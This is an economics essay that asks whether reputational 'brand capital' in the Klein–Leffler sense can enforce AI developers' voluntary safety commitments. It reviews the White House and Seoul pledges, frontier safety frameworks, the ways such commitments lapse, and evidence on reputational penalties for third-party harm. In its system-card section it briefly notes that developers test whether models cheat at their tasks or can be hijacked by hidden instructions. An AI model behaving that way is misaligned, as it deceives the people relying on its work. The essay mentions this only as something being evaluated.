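# Brand Capital as a Bond and the Record of Broken AI Safety Commitments

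## What a reputation is supposed to guarantee, and which AI promises are at issue

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do, or not do, something to limit the risks from its models. Developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others in the United States, Europe and China. Since 2023, many of them have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the models from theft and hold back any model they cannot make safe. OpenAI also promised to set aside part of its computing power for safety research. The companies made these promises voluntarily, for the most part without a contract or statute to enforce them. If nobody can sue over a broken commitment, what makes a developer keep it?

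A company may keep a promise because its managers meant it. Economists have another explanation, which doesn't depend on sincerity. A company with a trusted name can charge more than a company without one, and it loses the extra income if customers discover that it cheated them. Benjamin Klein, who formalized this idea with Keith Leffler in 1981, calls a company's brand-name capital "a form of collateral" in a short essay for Econlib, an online economics library. Brand capital is the present value of the extra profit that a trusted name earns, which the company cannot recover once trust is gone. A company's reputational bond is the future profit it would lose if it were caught breaking a promise, much like a deposit.

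Klein's main example is car tyres. Drivers cannot judge a tyre by looking at it, so they rely on the maker's name. In 2000 Bridgestone, the Japanese parent of Firestone, recalled defective Firestone tyres from Ford Explorers. Its share price fell nearly 20 percent within a day, and within about three weeks the company had lost nearly 40 percent of its value relative to the Japanese market, or about $7 billion. Bridgestone put the direct cost of the recall and the lawsuits at $754 million. Economists call the remaining $6.2 billion or so a reputational loss, meaning the fall in a company's value beyond fines, damages and repair costs. That figure is only as reliable as Bridgestone's estimate of its own bills, since investors who feared larger lawsuits would also have sold, but the gap between the estimate and the fall in value is very wide.

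Tyres are an easy case for the theory because a failed tyre is hard to hide and the people in danger are the customers, who can stop buying. Many AI safety promises, however, protect people who are not customers, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has kept its word.

### Where the promises come from

The first large set of commitments dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight of them with the Biden administration. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

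1. have testers inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
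6. publish a report with every significant new model;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The sixth promise is the most specific about what the public would get. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which GPT-4 and Claude 2 are given as examples of. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover nearly every flagship model since, but if the frontier moves as new models are released, they don't cover a new model that only matches the best rival. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

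Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that voluntary commitments like these carry no penalties, and that the White House created no mechanism to monitor these. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

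A zero in this exercise does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and apart from the reporting commitment, the companies had never promised to publish anything. A developer may have excellent security and good reasons not to disclose it. But this secrecy is a problem for the idea of a reputational bond, because customers can't reward or punish a company for its promises if they can't tell whether it kept them.

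The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start and four joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is much stronger than anything in the White House list, but the companies define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they reserved the right to change their approach as long as they published their reasons.

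The Seoul text contains no penalty either, and some of its supporters said at the time that it was not enough on its own. In the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

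The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments, but the law may still apply. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. When the White House commitments were announced, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC could enforce them. Another firm, DWT, was more cautious in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), which saw "some measure of accountability" in them. An FTC case would need a promise specific enough to be false, and much of the wording is too vague for that.

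### Safety frameworks and system cards

The third source of commitments is the companies' own safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance which model abilities would trigger which tests and safeguards. The research non-profit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

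The core of such a policy is a set of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 of its own policy. In the 2025 version, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reached that threshold, the company had to add stronger protection against misuse and theft. In May 2025, Anthropic did switch on such safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, so these promises sometimes do bind.

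Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. All twelve provide for revision, and developers have revised them often. Anthropic's policy, for example, reached its ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in under three years.

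*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of these policies and found the commitments so vague that readers struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. The median framework scored about 18 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of every rival would still score only 54 percent.

A system card, or model card, is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. The developer's promises are in its framework, which is published earlier. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, a typical example, covers how the model responds to harmful requests, child safety, political bias, attacks that hide instructions in the model's input, whether the model cheats at its tasks, and the tests that Anthropic's framework requires. Some developers have also promised to publish the cards themselves.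 In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic promised to release one with every future model. When a developer that made this promise omits a card, it breaks the promise and often removes the only place where an outsider could check its other promises.

### Four kinds of lapse

A lapse is any failure to keep a commitment as stated. Lapses come in four kinds, and the differences matter for anyone looking for a penalty.

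- A company misses a commitment when it does not do the thing at all. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no proper safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).
- It is late when it does the thing after the due date. Anthropic (2026), in its public log of changes to its policy, admits that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.
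- It narrows a commitment when the promise survives but covers less. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported.
- It withdraws a commitment when it takes the promise back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards; version 3.0, in February 2026, no longer bound the company to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

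The boundaries are not sharp. Anthropic responded to its three-day delay by lengthening the interval between evaluations to six months, so a late delivery led to a narrower promise. The company judged, plausibly, that the delay posed minimal risk and had improved the tests. The eight missing frameworks also differ. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of these documents, lists nothing for six signatories, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

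Developers say that rewriting a promise does not break it. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and the Seoul text expressly allows approaches to evolve. This position has some merit, since a company that learns a test is useless should change it. But a promise is of little use to the people relying on it if the company can revise it as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome. The word "lapse" covers both kinds of revision and leaves open whether the company is to blame.

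Several companies have made retreats of this sort. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. The institute is not neutral. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted, it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Its grades are judgements, but anyone can check the claim about pause pledges by comparing successive versions of the policies.

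### Who could make a lapse costly

A reputation works as a bond only if somebody notices the broken promise and penalizes the company for it. As early as 2024, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum commentary on the Seoul text, complained that people gave "almost no attention" to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. If somebody does notice, the penalty could come from customers, investors or governments, or, less obviously, from the company's own employees.

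Customers can respond to a broken promise by cancelling, buying less or refusing to pay as much. The cost to the developer would appear as a fall in paying users, sales or prices that begins when the lapse becomes public and that rivals do not share. The comparison with rivals is essential because the market is growing so fast that a developer could lose many customers over a lapse and still report record sales.

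Investors can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones. For a listed company, the standard way to measure their reaction is an event study, which compares the change in the share price after news with the change expected from the wider market. Klein's tyre figures are a simple version. A private company has no daily share price, so the evidence would have to come from a lower valuation or harsher terms at the next funding round. Either way, one has to subtract fines and legal bills to estimate the reputational loss.

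Governments have more ways to act than either. They can fine a company, obtain an order against it, cancel its contracts or pass a law. Fines and lost contracts are easy to count but sometimes hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, so the company was penalized for keeping a limit rather than dropping one. Laws are even harder to interpret. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, an example of codification, or turning a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But such a law burdens companies that kept their word as well as those that did not. To count it as a penalty, one would have to show that the lapses helped bring it about or that it burdens the offenders more.

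Employees can resign, turn down job offers or report what they have seen. They know about lapses that no outsider could detect, and Anthropic has a formal channel for staff to report violations of its policy. The measurable effects would be more departures than usual, especially among people who cite safety, and higher pay to attract replacements. Public resignations probably understate the discontent, since some companies hold former staff to agreements not to criticise them. The Future of Life Institute faults Meta for enforcing such an agreement.

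## How a brand name works as a bond in the Klein–Leffler model

The theory of the reputational bond begins with customers and leaves out everyone else who could punish a broken promise. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that no court would enforce a contract and that managers "place no value on honesty per se". In their model, a cheated customer can only shop elsewhere. They concluded that this threat keeps a seller honest only if the price is far enough above the costs the seller could avoid or recover by leaving the business.

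### Why a competitive price invites cheating

The Klein–Leffler model concerns a product whose quality buyers cannot check before they pay. A shopper can see that a washing machine meets some minimum standard, but not how quiet its motor will be at home. Buyers learn the quality by using the product, and they buy again when it wears out. If a firm sells any buyer something worse than it promised, all buyers know by the next purchase and never again trust that firm with a product they cannot inspect.

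The threat of losing customers would not deter cheating in an ordinary competitive market. Competition drives the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing extra on its future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. A cheating firm collects the high-quality price for one period on goods that cost less to make. Buyers anticipate this and refuse to pay more than the minimum quality is worth, so nobody can buy the better product.

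A higher price solves the problem. The price premium is the amount by which the price exceeds the lowest cost of supplying the promised quality. An honest firm earns the premium in every period, while a cheating firm earns it once, along with whatever it saves by cutting quality. Klein and Leffler call the present value of honesty W2 and the present value of cheating W3:

W2 = QR2 / r

W3 = QR3 / (1 + r)

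Here r is the interest rate over the time between purchases, and QR stands for quasi-rent, a firm's income above the costs it could avoid by shutting down. QR2 is one period's quasi-rent from honest production and QR3 is one period's quasi-rent from cheating. Dividing by r gives the present value of a payment that arrives every period forever, and dividing by 1 + r gives the value of a single payment at the end of the first period. The firm stays honest if W2 is larger than W3, or equivalently if

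QR3 / QR2 < (1 + r) / r

At 10 percent interest the right-hand side is 11, so a firm will keep its promise as long as one period of cheating pays less than eleven times as much as one period of honesty.

Raising the price increases both quasi-rents, so there may not always be a price that satisfies the condition. Klein and Leffler show that this depends on how far a cheating firm could expand. At 5 percent interest, a high enough price will keep the firm honest unless cheating would let it increase its output by more than 20 times. Most manufacturers could not do that. Klein and Leffler make an exception for money, which costs almost nothing to print, and they think this helps explain why governments usually supply it. Software is closer to money than to most manufactured goods in this respect, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power, which limits how fast a developer could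 expand.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier if each firm sells a fixed amount, an assumption Rasmusen and Perri make in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?* (2001). Suppose the promised quality costs 80 a unit to produce, the minimum quality costs 50, customers buy once a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent.

A firm that cheats this year saves 30 on each unit and gives up the premium in every later year. To deter it, those lost premiums must be worth at least 30. A premium of 3 a year forever is worth 3 / 0.10 = 30, so the price has to be

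80 + 0.10 × (80 − 50) = 83

This is the quality-assuring price. At 83, keeping the promise is worth as much to the firm as breaking it once, and at any higher price keeping it is worth more. The table shows how the comparison changes with the price and the interest rate.

| Interest rate | Price | Value of honesty (W2) | Value of cheating (W3) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0 | 27.3 | Cheat |
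| 10% | 82 | 20 | 29.1 | Cheat |
| 10% | 83 | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 10% | 85 | 50 | 31.8 | Keep the promise |
| 30% | 83 | 10 | 25.4 | Cheat |
| 30% | 89 | 30 | 30 | Equal |

At the quality-assuring price, the reputational bond is 30, equal to the saving from cheating. Klein and Leffler's general formula for brand capital does the same calculation for a whole firm, multiplying the premium by the number of units sold and dividing by r.

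The interest rate measures the firm's impatience. At 30 percent the bond still has to be 30, but future income is worth less today, so the premium must be 9 a year and the price rises to 89. If customers kept paying 83, the bond would shrink to 10 and the firm would cheat. A company can therefore become less trustworthy because it needs cash sooner, even if its products and its managers' characters stay the same.

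Klein and Leffler describe the premium as "protection money" that buyers pay to make the seller perform. If two cheap units do the job of one good one, buyers may prefer the cheap ones to paying the premium, and the market for the better product may never appear. Klein and Leffler expect more demand for assurance for products such as medicines, where extra quantity is a poor substitute for quality.

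### Why the firm must not be able to recover its deposit

Rivals cannot compete away the premium of 3 by charging 81, because buyers know that a firm charging 81 would do better to cheat. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by spending money on their names, such as on a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. In the example, a firm would be willing to spend up to 30 per unit of annual sales. If it spends the full 30, the premium of 3 a year is an ordinary 10 percent return. The firm then earns no more than it could elsewhere, but it still stands to lose the 30 if it cheats.

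The firm has 30 to lose only if it cannot recover the money it spent. Suppose it could get 20 by reselling what it bought. If it cheated, it would lose premiums worth 30 but get 20 back, so its net loss would be 10, and cheating would pay. Klein and Leffler therefore measure the firm's margin against its salvageable costs, meaning those it could recover by selling up or shutting down.

Production equipment can also serve as a deposit if it is hard to resell. Some franchise chains control the land their franchisees build on, so a franchisee who loses the franchise also loses the fixtures. By the same reasoning, a data centre whose chips any rival would rent is a poor deposit, however much it cost.

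Rasmusen and Perri think this part of the argument has a gap. Nothing in the basic model makes firms spend their premiums on signs and carpets, so a lucky group of trusted firms could keep the money as profit. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, has a more natural explanation of where the profit goes. Firms must first pay to build their reputations. In the example, a newcomer with no reputation has to charge 50 for a product that costs 80 to make, and loses 30 in its first year. After that it earns 3 a year, which at 10 percent interest exactly repays the loss. The quality-assuring price is again 83, but here the premium is the return on the first-year loss.

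### How buyers can tell that the bond exists

The calculation so far requires buyers to know that the good product costs 80 to make and the bad one 50. Rasmusen and Perri object that buyers usually don't know this. A price of 83 might include a premium of 3, or it might only cover the costs of an inefficient factory.

Klein and Leffler's answer to this difficulty was advertising. The content of an advertisement doesn't matter, as long as the advertisement is visibly expensive and the firm cannot get the money back. A firm that has spent 40 for every unit it sells in a year can recover that only from future premiums, since cheating once would bring in only about 30. A buyer who sees the spending can infer that the firm expects to be in business, and trusted, for a long time. On this view, it makes sense for firms to publicise the huge fees they pay celebrities, even if the celebrities don't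 use the product. Firms can also fake the signal. Klein and Leffler mention the trick of buying a local slot on a famous television programme and then promoting it as a national one.

Rasmusen and Perri turned this intuition into a formal model. If the example also includes less capable firms, for which high quality costs 90, those firms could never make money honestly at a price of 83, but they could sell the minimum quality for a year, make 33 and disappear. If buyers trust only firms that spend 33 on something conspicuous in their first year, these firms gain nothing by entering. A capable firm just breaks even, because 33 at the end of the year and its future premiums are both worth 30 today. The method fails if the less capable firms can make bad products more cheaply than the capable ones, because they could then match the spending and still profit.

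However, the company has to spend the money. It can cancel a budget it has only announced, so an announcement alone puts nothing at risk.

Even a capable and willing firm may be unable to get started. In the same model, if buyers expect every newcomer to cheat, they won't pay a premium. Without a premium, a newcomer has no reason to be honest, so the buyers' expectation proves correct.

### Last periods and growth

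Suppose everyone knows a firm will close in ten years. In the tenth year it has no future sales to protect, so it will cheat at any price, and buyers will pay only for the minimum quality. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating in the ninth year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so a brand name cannot work as a bond when the last period is known.

This unravelling depends on buyers knowing when the firm will close. Klein and Leffler say that a premium can still work if buyers know only that firms close sooner or later, although some buyers will deal with a firm in its final year. But the premium has to be larger. If the firm in the example had a 5 percent chance of closing each year, the premium would have to rise from 3 to about 4.7.

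A firm can face a last period without being near bankruptcy. If an AI developer's managers believed that one model would settle the competition for good, they would treat its release as the last period, and fear of losing later customers would not restrain them.

Economists have proposed partial remedies. An owner who plans to leave can sell the name, and so has a reason to protect it until the sale. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, shows that a market for names can survive even when everyone knows the end date, provided that customers don't see the change of owner. But in his model bad firms buy good names too. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that firms able to sell their trademarks earn smaller premiums while still in business. And an owner who cheated and sold the name before the news spread would get the deposit back. According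 to *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a seller may keep quality up even without future sales, because some customers can spot a flaw before buying, or because the law might punish fraud, even if the expected fine alone would be too small to deter it.

A firm with growing sales needs a smaller premium to keep it honest than a firm of the same size with steady sales, because it has more future income at stake. Klein and Leffler point this out in footnote 10, which deals with firms that set their own prices. If sales in the example grew by 5 percent a year, the premium could fall from 3 to about 1.4. But much of the bond would then depend on growth that hasn't happened yet. If growth stopped and the price stayed the same, the bond would fall to about 14, less than half the gain from cheating. A fast-growing AI developer could therefore have a very large bond while losing money, and a disappointing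 forecast unrelated to safety could remove much of that bond.

### What has to be true of buyers and sellers

Klein and Leffler state their assumptions openly, and several of them are demanding.

- Buyers can tell sellers apart. After the 1917 revolution, the Soviet government abolished brand names and even factory marks. As Klein recounts in his Econlib essay, shoppers could no longer avoid the bad factories, so every factory had a reason to cut quality. In the model, a firm that gets caught also cannot return to the industry under a new name.
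- News of cheating reaches every buyer before the next purchase, and nobody forgets it. If some buyers don't hear, or new ones keep arriving who know nothing of the past, the premium has to be higher.
- Buyers leave, all of them at once. This costs them nothing, because they can choose among other sellers that are just as good. The model has no place for people harmed by a product they never bought.
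- Managers want to maximise the firm's wealth over the long run. Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2017), in *Ownership, governance, and the brand-capital firm*, drop this assumption and study hired managers who don't own the company. They find that such a firm can protect its name only with a workable system of oversight, outside owners, and delayed pay that depends on the prices its products fetched.

The assumption about news matters most for safety commitments. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), an earlier version of his article, shows that slow or unreliable detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If buyers in the example took three years to discover the cheating, the price would have to be about 90. If they had only a one in ten chance of discovering it each year, the premium would have to be 30 and the price 110, and the bond would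 have to be 300, ten times what the firm saves by cheating for a year. A promise that outsiders can rarely check therefore needs a far larger bond than one they can check easily.

The model also treats a bad product as proof of cheating. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, defines quality more realistically, as the probability that a product turns out well. A careful firm will then sometimes have a failure, and a careless one will often have none. Klein cites the Tylenol case as evidence of the power of brand names, but it involved a failure without cheating. In 1982 seven people died after somebody tampered with the painkiller. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, lost $2 billion in market value, almost ten times its direct costs, although Klein accepts that the problem was not strictly its fault. The case is therefore weak evidence of what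 happens to a company that breaks a promise and has no disaster.

### When the bond is too small

In the example, cheating saves the firm 30 every year. In practice the saving varies, and Klein's later work is largely about the consequences. Suppose that in one difficult year keeping the promise costs the firm 45 more than breaking it. The bond is still 30, so the firm cheats, even though it was sincere when it made the promise and its customers were right to believe it. Klein uses the term "self-enforcing range" in *Why Hold-Ups Occur* for the conditions in which both sides still do better by keeping the agreement.

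For an AI developer, the obvious shock is a rival's release. A company may expect to lose little revenue from a month of safety testing when it promises the testing, but much more when a competitor is about to take its customers. A bond that was large enough when the company made the promise may then be too small.

Klein's remedy is to combine reputation with contracts. In *The role of incomplete contracts in self-enforcing relationships* (2002), he argues that reputational capital is limited because a firm can credibly offer only so much future income in return for behaving well today. Contract terms can cover part of the gap. If a court would award damages of 20 for a breach, the firm in the example would have 50 at stake and would keep its promise even in the difficult year. The contract only needs to reduce the temptation to break the promise to a level that reputation can deter. MacLeod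 goes further and concludes that repeat purchasing is not, in general, the most efficient way to enforce a promise. Performance pay or better courts can often work better.

Klein and Leffler thought that government quality standards might be cheaper than relying on brand names where contracts are expensive to write and the profit from cheating is high. Shapiro worked out how such standards affect reputations. If a law raised the minimum quality in the example from one that costs 50 to one that costs 65, cheating would save only 15, and the price could fall to 81.50. This would help buyers who want good products but hurt those who preferred the cheapest ones. It would also hurt firms that already have good names, because their brand capital would fall from 30 to 15.

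### What counts as a broken contract

Klein and Leffler explain in footnote 12 that they use "contract" to refer to "anticipated outcomes and not to verbal promises or written agreements". Buyers in the basic model know the seller's costs and can predict exactly when it will cheat. They never pay for quality they don't expect to receive, so no contract in this sense is ever broken.

A shop might promise a product worth 80 but charge only 50. Customers assume it's exaggerating, pay 50 and get a product worth 50. The shop has broken its word, but it hasn't disappointed anyone, and it loses no business because nobody was paying extra for the promise. Breaking a promise that nobody relied on is not a breach of contract in Klein and Leffler's sense.

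If an AI developer drops a safety commitment and its customers stay, the bond may have failed because customers relied on the commitment but didn't punish the lapse, or there may have been no bond because they never expected the developer to keep it. The second explanation can be offered after any lapse, so accepting it every time would make the theory impossible to refute. Telling the two apart requires evidence from before the lapse, such as a higher price that customers paid for the safer product, or a contract in which they asked for the commitment in writing.

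## Whether a brand bond covers promises made to the public

In the Klein–Leffler model, the customers a firm cheats are the ones who can punish it. Many AI safety commitments protect people who aren't the firm's customers. For example, a developer that checks whether its model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is protecting everyone the terrorist might kill, including people who have never used the model. Harm to people who don't buy from a firm, invest in it or work for it is called third-party harm, and it is hard to see why customers would punish a firm for it.

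Take again the firm that charges 83 for a product costing 80 to make, when the minimum quality costs 50. Now suppose that the extra 30 pays for safety tests that protect strangers, and that each customer would pay 5 for that protection. A rival sells the same product without the tests for 50. Customers choose the rival because they save 33 and give up something they value at only 5. Nobody pays the premium, so the firm has no brand capital attached to its promise and loses nothing by breaking it. Customers who valued the tests at 5 would still buy the rival's product even if each untested unit did 1,000 of damage to strangers.

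A catastrophe would hurt customers along with the rest of the public. But one customer's subscription barely changes how carefully a developer tests its models, so each customer has a reason to free-ride by buying the cheaper or better product and hoping that others will pay for safety.

### Who benefits from each commitment

The table sorts some typical commitments by the people they mainly protect.

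| Commitment | Mainly protects | What customers lose if the developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the service reliable and customers' data secure | Customers | Working time, confidential data |
| Test whether hidden instructions in an email or web page can hijack the model | Customers | Data or money, if an attack succeeds |
| Publish a system card with each model | Both | Information they could use to choose a model |
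| Have testers attack the model before release | Both | Depends on the flaws the testers would have found |
| Set aside computing power for safety research | Mostly outsiders | Perhaps a more dependable model some years later |
| Protect model weights from theft | Outsiders and the developer | Very little |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Outsiders | Nothing, and some prefer unmarked output |
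| Add safeguards to a model that could help make weapons | Outsiders | Nothing, and the model may refuse fewer harmless requests |
| Halt development or release at a danger threshold | Outsiders | Nothing, and they get the new model sooner |

In the last three rows, customers may gain when a developer breaks its promise. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a cheated customer is always worse off. For example, a developer that drops a promise to pause may please its customers, at least until something goes wrong.

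The promise to protect model weights is unusual because the weights are the developer's most valuable property. This gives the developer a reason to keep the promise even if nobody is watching, but it may provide only enough security to protect its own profits, which could be less than the public needs.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have looked for this difference between customers and third parties by estimating the reputational losses of companies accused of breaking the law.

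Reputational losses from fraud are large. Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. According to a press release from the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught finance, the companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and fines and other legal costs explained only 5.5 percent of the loss. The release attributes the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that had published false accounts. Part of the fall in these companies' value corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. After subtracting that part and the expected legal penalties, the researchers attributed the remaining 66.6 percent of the loss to reputation, more than 7.5 times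 the legal penalties.

The results are very different for pollution, which mostly harms people who don't trade with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about the size of the legal penalties. The figures here come from the investment firm Mirova's summary of the paper. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when an allegation was first reported. In the cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's market value, but share prices fell by an average of only 0.62 percent. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.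 Companies with larger fines lost more value, but the type of harm made no difference.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis on newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant. One might have expected the public to punish polluters more in the newer cases, since the original violations took place before social media and before many investors paid attention to a company's environmental record.

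In Flammer's (2013) event study of environmental news about US listed companies from 1980 to 2009, share prices fell significantly when companies behaved irresponsibly and rose when they behaved responsibly. Karpoff and colleagues also found a fall, which they attribute to legal penalties, but penalties cannot explain the rise. Investors may have expected customers or employees to reward the responsible companies, or expected stricter laws for which these companies would be ready.

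Fraud and pollution cases differ in more than the victim, including in the laws, courts and kinds of company involved. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison by taking both kinds of harm from one regulatory system. Between 2001 and 2011, Britain's financial regulator normally disclosed an investigation only after it was over, announcing the offence and the penalty together. Investors very rarely sued. The share price reaction therefore reflected nearly all the news at once, with no need to guess at future fines or lawsuits.

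Armour and colleagues began with 341 enforcement cases. They removed cases that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked to the press, or coincided with other news, which left 40. In 26 of these, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example by failing to check for money laundering or by manipulating the market in other companies' shares.

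| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Share price change over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines, as a share of company value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation, as a share of company value | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change left over, attributed to reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their value but suffered no detectable loss of reputation. Their small gain was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse. They also checked whether companies that harmed customers lost value only because they had to give up a profitable practice. Losses were no larger when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, which suggests the cause was lost reputation.

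The study's main claim is that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines. This is roughly right for fines alone, but the ratio is closer to five if compensation is included. With only 14 cases, the margin of error is wide enough that companies that harmed third parties could have lost 1.5 percent of their value on average without the study detecting it. The evidence for a gap between the two groups is stronger, although the gap shrinks from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points after allowing for company size, industry, the penalty and the financial crisis. Larger companies also lost proportionately less, which may matter for the biggest AI developers.

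The evidence from product recalls is mixed, though they should be a strong case for the theory because the people at risk are usually the buyers. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that car and drug makers lost more in share value than their recalls directly cost. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected what they saw as errors of method, and found little evidence of significant losses. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* used a much larger sample, 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014, and again found that share prices fell when a recall was announced. That fall alone doesn't prove a loss of reputation, because the direct cost of a recall could also lower the share price.

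In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic used recalls and share prices to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a company's value. In that model, a recall lowers the company's price and value, and both then recover steadily until the next defect. In Klein and Leffler's model, a company that cheats loses all its customers permanently. If Jovanovic's model is closer to the truth, a company that breaks a promise loses only part of its bond and can earn it back.

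The recall studies leave the size of the bond uncertain even when customers are the victims. The evidence that companies lose less reputation when they harm third parties is more consistent, and it holds for American polluters in two periods and for British financial firms. Armour and colleagues argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for third-party harm, because the market won't.

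### Five premises behind the argument

Someone who believes that reputation will make AI developers keep their safety commitments needs five things to be true:

1. Buyers care whether the developer keeps the commitment.
2. They can find out when it doesn't.
3. They can switch to another developer.
4. The developer earns a premium that depends on their trust.
5. The developer values that future income more than what it gains from the lapse.

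If any one of them is false, the bond fails.

The evidence on pollution and money laundering suggests that buyers mostly don't care about harm to strangers. But many of a developer's customers are businesses, which have customers and regulators of their own. A bank that uses a model to assess loans will suffer if the model discriminates against applicants, even though the applicants never bought anything from the developer. That gives the bank a selfish reason to want the model tested for bias. A buyer has such a reason only when the harm would lead back to it. If some other customer started a pandemic with the model's help, nobody would hold the bank responsible.

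Customers might also treat a broken promise to the public as a sign that the developer will break its promises to them. The British cases count against this, since investors who learned that a bank had neglected its money-laundering checks did not mark down its shares as if they expected it to cheat its customers too. But money-laundering checks are a routine legal duty, and neglecting them may reveal less about a company's character than publicly breaking a promise about safety.

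People sometimes punish a cheat who has not harmed them. MacLeod cites Avner Greif's research on the medieval Maghribi traders, who needed to stop their agents from stealing the goods they carried. The traders relied on the whole community to enforce honesty, so an agent who cheated one merchant could lose the business of the rest. But each of those merchants might have hired the same agent next, whereas most people whom a dangerous AI model threatens have no business to withhold from its developer.

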